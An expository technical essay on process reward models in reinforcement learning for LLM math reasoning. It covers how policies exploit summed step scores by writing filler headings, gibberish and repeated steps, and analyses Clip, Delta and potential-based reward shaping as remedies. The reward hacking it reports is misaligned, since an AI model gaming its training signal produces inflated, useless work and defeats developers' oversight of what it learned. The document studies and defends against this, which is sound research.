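# Capping and Differencing Process Rewards: Do They Stop Exploitation, and Do They Keep the Optimal Policy?

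## Step scores as rewards, and how a policy exploits their sum

Process rewards are scores for the intermediate steps of a solution, rather than its final answer. Developers of language models use them in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to favour outputs that earn higher scores. In mathematics, a program can easily score the final answer by comparing it with the known one. But a solution may have dozens of steps, and a single score at the end gives them all the same credit or blame. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the reasoning version of an old problem, delayed reward.

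Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that rewarding a small model with a score for every step could leave it worse at mathematics than before training, because it learned to write more steps instead of better ones. They proposed two fixes: Clip, which caps each step's reward at zero, and Delta, which rewards the difference between neighbouring step scores.

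### States, returns and the policy gradient

The model in training is the *policy*. It assigns a probability to every possible next step, given the *prefix*, which is the question and everything the model has written so far. In reinforcement learning terms, the prefix is the *state* and writing a step is an action. The next state is the old prefix plus the new step, so the transition is not random. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) models reasoning this way, with one action per step, while *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats each token (a word or word fragment) as an action. Both descriptions give the same total reward when rewards arrive only at the ends of steps.

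Here $p_0$ is the question, $p_k$ is the prefix after step $k$, and $K$ is the number of steps. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a second trained model that reads $p_k$ and outputs a *step score* $r_k$ between 0 and 1. The *success reward* is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The *return* of a solution is the sum of its rewards. An *optimal policy* maximizes the expected return, which is the average over questions and the policy's random choices.

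Under the success reward alone, every policy that always ends on the right answer is optimal, however many steps it takes. Adding even a tiny reward per step is therefore enough to favour the longest solutions.

Training does not jump to an optimal policy. A *policy-gradient* method samples solutions from the current policy and then raises or lowers the probability of each step in them, in proportion to a weight:

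$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla \log \pi(s_k \mid p_{k-1})\,\bigl(G_k - b(p_{k-1})\bigr)\right]$$

Here $s_k$ is the $k$-th step and $\pi(s_k \mid p_{k-1})$ is the probability the policy gave it. $G_k$ is the *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from step $k$ onward. Earlier rewards drop out because step $k$ could not have affected them. The *baseline* $b$ is typically an estimate of the expected return-to-go from the prefix $p_{k-1}$, so a step gains probability when the return-to-go is higher than expected. The baseline may depend on the prefix but not on $s_k$, so it reduces noise without changing the expected update. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, proves this by showing that the baseline's contribution to the expected update is $b$ times the gradient of the sum of all action probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1.

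If the rewards are the step scores themselves, then $G_k$ includes the score of every later step, so a step that opens a long solution receives a large weight regardless of its own merit. The baseline does not prevent this because it tracks the average. A solution with more steps than average comes out above the baseline, so the policy learns to write longer solutions, and the average rises too.

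### The objective

Gao and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far a single update can move the policy. The quantity they maximised has three parts:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k \;+\; \lambda \cdot \text{Correct} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(s \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid q)}\right]$$

The first part is the sum of the step scores and the second is the success reward. In the third, $q$ is the question, $s$ is the whole solution and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy of the model. The expected value of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference, so this part keeps the model near its starting point. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 1, $\lambda$ was 5 and $\beta$ was 0.1. The objective has no discount, so a score on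 the hundredth step counts as much as one on the first.

With these coefficients, a right answer adds about as much to the return as five or six well-scored steps. In an example with invented but ordinary numbers, a correct solution with four steps, each scored 0.95, has a return of 3.8 + 5 = 8.8 before the KL penalty. A rambling wrong solution with twenty steps, each scored 0.5, has a higher return of 10 before the penalty.

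The KL penalty discourages filler only weakly. If the original model would write a certain filler step once in a thousand times, and the trained policy writes it every time, the penalty for that step is 0.1 × ln 1000, or about 0.69. A filler step scored 0.9 therefore still gives a net gain of about 0.21. The penalty per step probably also shrinks as padding accumulates, because after forty near-identical steps even the original model is no longer unlikely to write another.

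### Where the scores come from

Whether a filler step can score 0.9 depends on what the PRM learned to predict. Human step labels are expensive, and PRM800K, the best-known set, needed about 800,000 of them for 12,000 problems. Gao and colleagues therefore used the automatic labeling method from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer.

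Gao and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each training question from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. After each step of a solution, they had the same model complete the rest eight times. They labelled the step correct if at least one completion reached the right answer, and incorrect otherwise. They then trained the PRM to predict these labels.

Wang and colleagues call the any-of-eight rule *hard estimation*. They also describe a *soft* version, in which the label is the fraction of completions that succeed, but say they prefer the hard one for convenience, because its two labels fit an ordinary language-modelling pipeline. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) also requires only one correct completion.

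This criterion is lenient, since the label is positive if even one of eight completions succeeds. If each completion from some prefix succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a positive label is $1-(1-p)^8$. A step that halves $p$ from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers that chance only from 99.6% to 90%. *Athena* (2025), a paper on reward models for reasoning over images and text, also points out that a strong completer can reach the right answer even from incorrect steps. In the runs described below that train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the completer had 7 billion parameters.

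Adding a filler step to a sound solution, such as a line that announces a plan and does nothing, does not change how often completions from the prefix succeed. The label therefore stays positive, and a PRM that has learned its labels well gives the filler the same high score as the real step before it. This score is correct, because the prefix still leads to the answer. Soft labels would not change it, because the fraction of successful completions stays the same.

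Adding such scores up causes the problem. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes PRMs whose labels express a step's expected contribution to the final answer from PRMs whose labels express whether the step itself is correct. The recipe of Wang and colleagues belongs to the first type, even though Gao and colleagues describe their PRM as an estimate of whether the steps so far are correct. An estimate of eventual success describes the current state of the solution. If the policy receives the full estimate as a reward after every step, the sum counts the same chance of success repeatedly, and the policy controls how many times because it decides where each step ends.

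### What the policy learned

The test case was Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model by Alibaba, on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Before training, it solved 24.90% of the test problems under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Five epochs of training with the success reward alone raised accuracy to 30.58%. With the step scores added, accuracy was 11.16% after the first epoch. Gao and colleagues reported that figure because performance fell sharply in later epochs.

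Over the same run, the length of the solutions and the number of steps rose steeply. The printed sample, a solution to a problem about finding the tenth term of a short number sequence, shows what the extra steps were. It opens with headings such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve", which contain no mathematics but which the PRM scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Much later, there are steps that consist of an emoji or a single word, with scores between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole sample has a return of 146.42, and since no step can score above 1, it must have more than 140 steps.

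The sample shows two weaknesses. The headings score high because a competent completer could still solve the problem after reading them. The late gibberish scores low, so the PRM did partly detect that it was bad, though it had probably seen little like it in training. (Pan and colleagues point out that a policy drifts during reinforcement learning into text far from anything the reward model was trained on.) But on a scale from 0 to 1, even a low score is a positive reward, and 39 worthless steps at 0.13 each add up to more reward than a correct answer. A better PRM would fix the second weakness only if it gave bad steps scores of practically zero, and it would not fix the first as long as its labels meant the same thing.

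Gao and colleagues also tried an outcome reward model, which gives one learned score to the finished solution. Accuracy was 30.57%, indistinguishable from that with the success reward alone, and neither length nor step count behaved differently. With a single score at the end, a policy can't collect more scores by adding steps, so the result fits the view that the problem comes more from summing step scores than from using a learned reward.

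This evidence comes from one ablation on one small model from 2024, and training on summed step scores does not always end in collapse. Wang and colleagues had already trained with step-by-step rewards from their own PRM. They reported that Mistral-7B rose from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% for the same model trained with an outcome reward model. Their learning rate was lower, and they limited sequences to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for padding. Either difference could explain why the exploit did not appear, but no experiment isolates them. I think the sum is exploitable in principle, but training with a low learning rate or a tight length cap may stop before the policy learns the exploit.

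Later papers also describe step-level exploitation. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) saw models break simple operations into needless sub-steps once the average step score was included in the reward. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) lists step-splitting as a vulnerability of its own method.

### Synthetic padding, and two corrections for length

To check the diagnosis without a training run, Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution by hand and compared the return of each padded version with that of the original. The original was a three-step answer to a word problem about sharing out 220 baseball cards. They padded it by appending nonsense steps such as "Step done" and "Step end", by repeating a step from the middle, or by repeating the last sentence, which states the answer. A positive difference in return means that the reward ranks the padded version above the original.

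With raw step scores, nonsense steps and repeated middle steps both produced far higher returns than the original. The PRM evidently did not score meaningless repetition as poor work.

They ran the same comparison on two standard remedies for rewards that favour long outputs. *Length normalization* divides every step score by the number of steps, so the return becomes an average:

$$r'_k = \frac{1}{K}\, r_k$$

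An average cannot grow without limit, and normalization avoided the huge returns that the raw scores gave to nonsense and to repeated middle steps. It failed when the last sentence was repeated, because enough repetitions raised the padded solution's score above the original's. If each repetition counts as a step, this is probably because a restatement of a correct answer tends to score above the average and so raises it. For example, three steps scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 average 0.8, and adding five restatements scored 0.95 raises the average to 0.89.

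The *length penalty* subtracts something for each step. Gao and colleagues describe it as a constant penalty per step, but the formula they print is

$$r'_k = r_k - k \cdot c$$

which subtracts more from each successive step. Whichever version they ran, it did worse than normalization, with high returns for padding in the first two tests and, after enough repetitions, in the third as well.

Under the printed formula, padding eventually stops raising the return, but this can take many steps. With $c = 0.01$, a filler step scored 0.93 still adds to the return up to the ninety-second step. The formula also penalizes a long solution without padding as much as a padded one of the same length. Under a constant penalty, filler that scores above $c$ raises the return no matter how many steps the policy adds. Raising $c$ above the filler scores would stop the padding, but the empty headings in the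 printed sample scored up to 0.98. A penalty that large would make the net reward negative for almost every step, including useful ones, and the policy would then gain by leaving out work that the problem needs.

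## The view that bounding the return is enough: the Clip and Delta transformations

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to keep the PRM unchanged but transform its scores before training, so that no solution, however long, can receive more than a fixed amount of process reward.

With raw step scores, the highest possible return grows with the number of steps and soon exceeds the reward of 5 for a correct answer, so a model can gain by padding its solution. On this view, if the total process reward is capped well below 5, padding can never earn as much as a correct answer, even if the PRM scores filler as highly as real work.

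Cheng and colleagues independently reached the same diagnosis. They argue that when rewards are summed, the range of possible returns depends on the number of steps as well as the range of the scores, and long solutions get excessive values. They trained their PRM on PRM800K, whose human labels mark whether each step is correct, and training the policy on the summed scores still collapsed at the very beginning. The failure therefore does not depend on the automatic labels that Gao and colleagues used.

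A competing explanation is that the scores themselves are at fault. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) measured repetition in a model's output by counting recurring word sequences. With two existing types of process reward, the reward rose quickly while the text became more repetitive and accuracy fell. The paper concludes that these rewards fail to distinguish reasoning from superficial repetition, and it proposes a reward model that ties each step more closely to the final outcome. Gao and colleagues argue that a developer can stop the exploit without a better reward model, by changing how the scores add up.

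### Clip

The Clip transformation subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step score and caps the result at zero:

$$r^{\text{clip}}_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

Clip subtracts a constant length penalty from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero. With a plain penalty of 0.5, a filler step scored 0.93 still earns 0.43, and forty such steps earn 17.2. Under Clip with $\eta = 0.5$, the same forty steps earn nothing. No step can earn more than zero, so the process part of the return cannot exceed zero, and adding a step cannot raise the return if the other scores stay the same.

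The threshold $\eta$ determines which steps are penalized. At $\eta = 0$, no score falls below the threshold, so every process reward is zero and training uses the success reward alone. At $\eta = 1$, every step that scores less than 1 receives a negative reward, which discourages useful work just as a large length penalty does. Gao and colleagues want an intermediate value, so that most steps receive exactly 0 and only low-scoring steps receive a negative reward. Most steps then have no effect on the return, so training doesn't push the policy to write more or fewer of them.

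Such a threshold exists only if the PRM scores ordinary steps and bad steps far enough apart. Gao and colleagues' sample solution suggests that it does, at least in extreme cases. With a threshold of 0.5, the empty headings would receive 0, and 39 steps of gibberish late in the solution, scored 0.13 each, would reduce the return by 14.4.

### Delta

The Delta transformation leaves the scores uncapped and takes differences between neighbours. For a solution with $K$ steps, the reward for step $k$ is

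$$r^{\Delta}_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

Under Delta, the process reward for each step except the last two is its score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets no process reward. Gao and colleagues drop the last score because they consider the success reward sufficient guidance for that step. By then the solution is complete and a program can check its answer, so the PRM's estimate of whether it will succeed adds little.

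Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current step's, so a step's immediate reward is higher when the next step is worse. This order is surprising, because a natural way to reward progress would be to subtract the previous step's score from the current step's. Delta's order would be absurd if training weighted each step by its immediate reward. But a policy-gradient method weights a step by its return-to-go, and Gao and colleagues chose the differences to give the right return-to-go.

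### Theorem 1

Their Theorem 1 gives the return-to-go under Delta for any token in step $k$:

$$G_k = \begin{cases} \alpha\, r_k + \text{Correct} & \text{if } k < K \\ \text{Correct} & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The theorem refers to tokens because the model writes token by token, and every token in a step is followed by the same rewards. Gao and colleagues leave out the KL penalty and the coefficient $\lambda$ on correctness here.

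For any step before the last, the process rewards still to come are the differences from step $k$ to step $K-2$, followed by the plain score of step $K-1$:

$$\alpha\left[\sum_{i=k}^{K-2}(r_i - r_{i+1}) + r_{K-1}\right]$$

Writing out the sum gives

$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1}$$

The process rewards from step $k$ onward telescope to $r_k$, because every later score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The plain score at the second-to-last step cancels the final $-r_{K-1}$. If $k$ is itself the second-to-last step, there are no differences to add, and the sum is just the plain score, which is again $r_k$. No process reward remains at the last step, so its return-to-go is the success reward alone.

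Two properties follow. The return of the whole solution is the first step's score times $\alpha$, plus the success reward. With $\alpha = 1$, the process part cannot exceed 1, however many steps the policy writes. And the return-to-go from any step does not depend on later scores, so a step no longer gains weight because many well-scored steps come after it. Gao and colleagues conclude that the expected update is

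$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla \log \pi(s_k \mid p_{k-1})\,\bigl(\alpha\, r_k + \text{Correct}\bigr)\right]$$

(For the last step, the theorem removes the $\alpha\, r_k$ term, but the printed gradient keeps it.) On this account, training raises a step's probability according to the score of the prefix it completes and the correctness of the final answer.

This result holds only without discounting. If each step's reward had 0.9 times the weight of the previous step's, neighbouring scores would no longer cancel exactly, and later steps would still have some influence.

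### Clip followed by Delta

Gao and colleagues also combine the two by applying Clip to every score and then taking Delta differences of the clipped scores. The proof still holds unchanged because it relies only on each score appearing in two neighbouring differences. The return-to-go from step $k$ becomes $\alpha \min(r_k - \eta, 0)$ plus correctness, and the process part of the whole return is the first step's clipped score.

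A five-step solution shows how the three versions differ. Suppose its steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, with a threshold of 0.5 and $\alpha = 1$. The third step contains a mistake from which the solution partly recovers.

| Step | Step score | Clip reward | Delta reward | Clip-Delta reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
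| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 3.3 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |

The Delta rewards add up to 0.9, the first score, as the theorem requires. The Clip-Delta rewards add up to 0, the first clipped score. But the individual Delta rewards look wrong. Step 2 earns 0.5, five times as much as step 1, even though step 1 has the higher score. This happens only because step 3 is bad.

The returns-to-go in the table below correct this. Each entry is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, excluding the success reward, which would add the same amount to every entry.

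| Step | Raw scores | Clip | Delta | Clip-Delta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.3 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Delta, step 2 has a return-to-go of 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.8, which equals its own score. The inflated reward and the negative reward that follows it cancel out. Step 3 has the lowest return-to-go of the first four steps, as it should.

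With raw scores, the return-to-go mostly measures how many steps are left. The bad third step has a return-to-go of 1.6, higher than that of either better step after it. Clip removes that effect, but its rewards still add up, so the loss of 0.2 at step 3 also counts against steps 1 and 2. Penalizing them somewhat may be fair, since they led to the mistake, but here they scored well. Combining Clip and Delta confines the loss to step 3.

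### Whether a bound is the right condition

With these transformations, padding a long solution gains the policy very little. In the invented example from earlier, a correct solution had four steps scored 0.95 each, and a rambling wrong one had twenty steps scored 0.5 each. Raw scores gave the correct solution a return of 8.8 and the wrong one 10. With a threshold of 0.5, Clip and Clip-Delta both give the correct solution 5 and the wrong one 0. Delta gives them 5.95 and 0.5.

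Gao and colleagues also ran their synthetic padding test on the transformed rewards, using the same baseball-card problem. Both Clip and Delta bounded the returns of the padded versions. Under Clip, the return also fell as the repeated part grew longer, so the PRM must have scored at least some of the repeated steps below the threshold. Under Delta, padding after the first step should not change the return, because the return depends only on the first score.

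But an upper limit on the return cannot be the whole explanation, because length normalization also has one and still failed the test with the repeated last sentence. The same weakness appeared in later training runs. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested a common blend that adds the average step score, weighted by 0.8, to the reward for a correct outcome. The policy's responses grew uncontrollably longer as it added verbose and repetitive steps that raised the average. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the blend reached an average accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 37.2% for training without process rewards. In the step-splitting runs of Rahman and colleagues, the step average made up only 40% of the reward, and a verdict on the whole solution made up the rest.

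Under Clip and Delta, unlike averaging, extra steps do not raise the return. *Cliff* (2026), which proposes process rewards based on the first mistake in a solution, gives two conditions that together rule out exploitation through length. A correct solution must always outrank an incorrect one, and an incorrect solution must not gain from lengthening the part before its first mistake. The paper states these conditions in terms of total advantage, meaning reward relative to a baseline, but they translate easily to returns. Delta meets both with the coefficients that Gao and colleagues used, because a wrong solution earns at most 1, a right one earns at least 5, and lengthening the sound part beyond its first step does not change the return. Clip meets the length condition but cannot guarantee the ranking, because its negative rewards have no lower limit.

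This suggests a stronger version of Gao and colleagues' argument, in which the return must have a ceiling and must not rise when the policy adds steps. *Cliff* treats the condition on length as stricter than robust training needs. Lengthening the sound part of a solution is an exploit only if the added text is padding or repetition. Rewarding real reasoning that takes the solution further before it goes wrong is desirable, and telling the two apart requires judging the content. Under Delta, two wrong solutions with the same first score have the same return, even if one goes wrong at the third step and the other at the thirtieth. The weights on their individual steps still differ, because each weight depends on its own step's score.

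Delta also does not discourage padding, since a correct solution followed by a page of repetition has the same return as the clean version. This may matter, because Cheng and colleagues found that long, highly repetitive solutions that their answer checker had marked correct could make training collapse within five gradient steps. They used different rewards, so this does not show that Delta would fail the same way. Clip discourages padding if the repeated steps score below its threshold, but not if they score above it.

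A ceiling on the return addresses only exploits that make solutions longer. Cheng and colleagues also list exploits in which the model writes a single step or none, and Rahman and colleagues observed a collapse to single-step solutions under an existing reward scheme without step penalties. Under Clip, one step that scores above the threshold reaches the maximum process reward of 0, and every further step may lower it. Delta gives a small incentive against single-step solutions. A one-step solution earns no process reward because its only step is also its last, while a two-step solution keeps its first step's score.

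## The view that only potential differences are safe: the theory of reward shaping

Capping the process reward limits what a policy can gain by padding, but it does not guarantee that the best policy under the new reward is also the best under the success reward. *Reward shaping* means adding rewards to a task to guide learning. Its theory sets a stricter standard called *policy invariance*, which requires the added reward to leave the set of optimal policies unchanged.

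The case for this standard starts from the purpose of a step reward, which is to help the policy learn to solve problems sooner without teaching it something else. Gao and colleagues' padding test could only catch exploits that they had thought of, whereas a proof of invariance rules out every exploit at the optimum, including those that a policy would find only after much more training. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) object in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that shrinking the bonus until the bad behaviour disappears can make it less useful and still does not generally preserve the optimum.

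### What goes wrong with other bonuses

In the best-known failure, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each move costs 1, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. If a developer adds a bonus of 3 for each of the three earlier moves towards the goal, moving forward and then back earns a total of 1 instead of costing 2, so the agent can collect more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

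Subtracting 3 for each move away from the goal fixes this. Going back and forth then lowers the total reward by 2 again. Every route from the first position to the goal gets the same total bonus of 9, so the bonus no longer affects which route is best.

In a similar failure, a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts this example from the 1999 paper that founded the theory. Raw step scores have the same flaw, because nothing later subtracts the reward the policy collects along the way.

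### The theorem and its proof

The founding paper, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), studies *Markov decision processes*. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps in the future counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one.

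A *potential* $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. *Potential-based shaping* adds the following reward to every move from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem is that every optimal policy of the original task is optimal in the shaped task, and vice versa. The proof is a telescoping sum. Over $T$ steps, the shaping rewards add up to

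$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each step adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$, and the next step subtracts it. If the task goes on forever with $\gamma$ below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy does not choose its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount.

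The same argument applies from any later state. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. Shaping changes this to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ does not depend on $a$, the ranking of actions in $s$ stays the same.

Klassen notes that these identities hold for every policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal ones. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best return in the shaped task falls 0.1 short in the original. This matters in practice because training rarely reaches an optimum.

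Any potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, though a bad one may slow learning. The ideal potential is the optimal value $V^*(s)$, the highest expected return available from each state. With it, the best action in every state has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Ng and colleagues tested a rough estimate of $V^*$ on a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. They reported that potentials of this kind can substantially reduce learning time, though later work showed that giving the agent better initial value estimates has the same effect.

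A PRM trained on the labels of Wang and colleagues estimates whether a prefix can still lead to the right answer. It is therefore a natural approximation of $V^*$ under the success reward, and so a natural choice of potential.

### Why other bonuses are unsafe in general

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards by a positive factor, adding a potential difference is the only transformation guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

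An example with no discount shows how a bonus that is not a potential difference can change the optimal policy. Suppose two routes lead from state A to state B, and a bonus totals 0.3 along the first and 0.1 along the second. No potential can produce this, because potential differences add up to $\Phi(B) - \Phi(A)$ on both routes. Now suppose the original reward is 0.1 higher along the second route. The second route is better, but adding the bonus gives the first a higher total reward. For every bonus that is not a potential difference, there is a task in which adding it makes a suboptimal policy optimal.

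The converse concerns what a developer can guarantee without studying the task at hand. It does not show that such a bonus misleads the agent in that task. *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of course notes, calls the result a partial converse because its proof assumes that the transition dynamics are complete, and credits Jenner and colleagues (2022) with a similar result under weaker assumptions. The notes trace the theorem's other direction, that potential differences are safe, to Porteus (1975), who called it the transformation method.

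For a known task, a weaker condition is enough. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, prove that maximizing process rewards preserves outcome-optimal behaviour exactly when, at every point, every action that maximizes the process return also maximizes the final outcome. A bonus can meet this condition without being a potential difference. But checking the condition requires knowing which actions are best for the outcome, which is what the developer hopes training will discover. Checking whether a bonus is a potential difference requires only its formula. Supporters of the stricter standard can therefore accept that the weaker condition is enough and still prefer potentials.

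### Tasks that end

Ng and colleagues proved their theorem for tasks that continue forever or end in one fixed state, which the agent can never leave. A written solution can end in many different states, so the proof does not apply. After $N$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the policy influences $s_N because it chooses where to stop.

Suppose the success reward is 1, there is no discount, and the potential is twice the PRM's score. A wrong solution ends with a score of 0.9 and a right one with 0.3. Leaving out the $-\Phi(s_0)$ that they share, the wrong solution has a return of $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$ and the right one $1 + 2 \times 0.3 = 1.6$, so the policy gains by finishing on a wrong solution that the PRM scores highly.

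Forbes and colleagues describe a correction by Grześ (2017) that sets the potential of the last state in every episode to zero, whichever state it is and whenever the episode ends. In the example, the right solution then beats the wrong one by exactly 1, as it should.

The correction comes in the last step, whose reward must subtract whatever potential the solution has built up. The table uses the five step scores from the earlier example and an assumed PRM score of 0.5 for the question alone.

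| Step | Step score | Shaping reward, uncorrected | Shaping reward, zero at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Sum | | 0.2 | −0.5 |

With the correction, the sum is −0.5 for every solution to this question instead of depending on the last score. Every solution receives a correction at its last step, so the last reward of −0.6 here is not a punishment for finishing.

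Without a discount, the final potential only has to be the same for every ending. In Klassen's bicycle example the goal has a potential of 9, which is harmless because there is one goal and no discount. With a discount, a constant $c$ at the end would contribute $\gamma^N c$, which depends on when the policy stops. A final potential of zero is safe with or without a discount.

### Potentials that change during training

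A developer may want to retrain the PRM while the policy trains, since the policy's text drifts away from what the PRM has seen. The potential then changes too. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to potentials that depend on time as well as state:

$$F(s, t, s', t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

The same proof holds as long as consecutive differences use the same score for the state they share. If the PRM scores a prefix at 0.6 when the policy reaches it and at 0.8 when the policy moves on, the two terms sum to −0.2 instead of cancelling.

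Recent papers disagree on whether this guarantee covers a potential that is still learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states it for a potential that does not change over time. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) warns that if the potential updates together with the policy, the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly", and advises freezing the potential. Forbes and colleagues, however, allow the potential to depend on the whole history of training. They prove that invariance holds as long as the expected contribution of the shaping terms, from any point onward, does not depend on the action the policy takes at that point.

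For written solutions, differenced process rewards meet that condition if the PRM scores each prefix once, both neighbouring differences use that score, and the finished solution has a potential of zero. A developer can follow these rules by updating the PRM only between batches of solutions. Within each batch, every solution to a question then has the same offset. Updating the PRM changes the offset but not the optimal policies.

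This protects the optimum but does not ensure that learning goes smoothly. A value network trained to predict returns under the old potential will be wrong under the new one until it learns the new returns. Bahrpeyma considers the relationship between the speed of adaptation and the stability of the learner unresolved. Zhang and colleagues' advice to freeze the potential is therefore a sensible precaution, even though invariance does not strictly require it.

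### What the theorem requires of text

In text, each prefix contains everything before it, so a policy can never return to an earlier state. It therefore cannot collect reward by going in circles, but it could do so by making its answer longer. There is also only one route from the question to any given prefix, so the example of two routes with different bonuses cannot arise.

This makes the theorem much simpler. For any step reward, we can define the potential of an unfinished prefix as the total reward the solution has collected so far. With no discount, each reward is then the potential after the step minus the potential before it. Forbes and colleagues observe more generally that any reward is a difference of potentials at every step except the last. For text, then, the terminal condition is the only constraint, so a step reward is potential-based shaping if and only if it adds up to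 the same total for every complete solution to a question.

Raw step scores fail this test because the last step never cancels the rewards from the earlier steps. In the sample solution that Gao and colleagues printed, the last step would need a reward well below −100 to restore invariance.

The theorem's guarantee covers differences of potentials, so it does not extend to raw PRM scores, which are themselves potentials because they estimate value, the ideal potential. If two consecutive prefixes both score 0.93, the filler step between them gets a reward of 0 under shaping and 0.93 under raw scores. This would be true even with a perfect PRM.

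With no discount and a terminal potential of zero, the return of every solution $s$ to question $q$ is

$$\lambda \cdot \text{Correct}(s) - \Phi(q)$$

The offset $\Phi(q)$ may differ between questions, but the policy does not choose the question. Padding neither raises nor lowers the return.

The result also holds with the KL penalty that Gao and colleagues used. Write $R(s)$ for the return before that penalty. If the policy can represent any distribution over solutions, the one that maximizes the penalized objective is

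$$\pi^*(s \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid q)\, e^{R(s)/\beta}}{\sum_{s'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(s' \mid q)\, e^{R(s')/\beta}}$$

Adding a constant to every $R(s)$ multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, so $\pi^*$ does not change.

The KL penalty also makes the converse much stricter. Without it, a bonus could favour some wrong solutions over others and do no harm, as long as right ones still scored higher. With it, the optimum gives some probability to every solution the reference model could write, and any difference in bonus between two solutions changes their relative odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.1 for one solution multiplies its odds against the other by $e$, or about 2.7, and an extra 0.5 multiplies them by about 148. The only step rewards that leave this optimum unchanged are those with the same total for every solution, which are exactly the potential differences.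 For KL-regularized training, the claim that only potential differences are safe therefore holds for every question, without the need for a specially constructed environment.

Shaping with a potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so it also preserves the faults of the success reward. A padded solution that ends on the right answer earns as much as a clean one, and so does a lucky guess after bad reasoning. Making the policy avoid padding and bad reasoning even when the answer is right requires changing the optimal policy, which no potential can do.

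### Uses of the theorem for language models

Several papers from 2026 apply the theorem to language models, and most claim less than the full guarantee.

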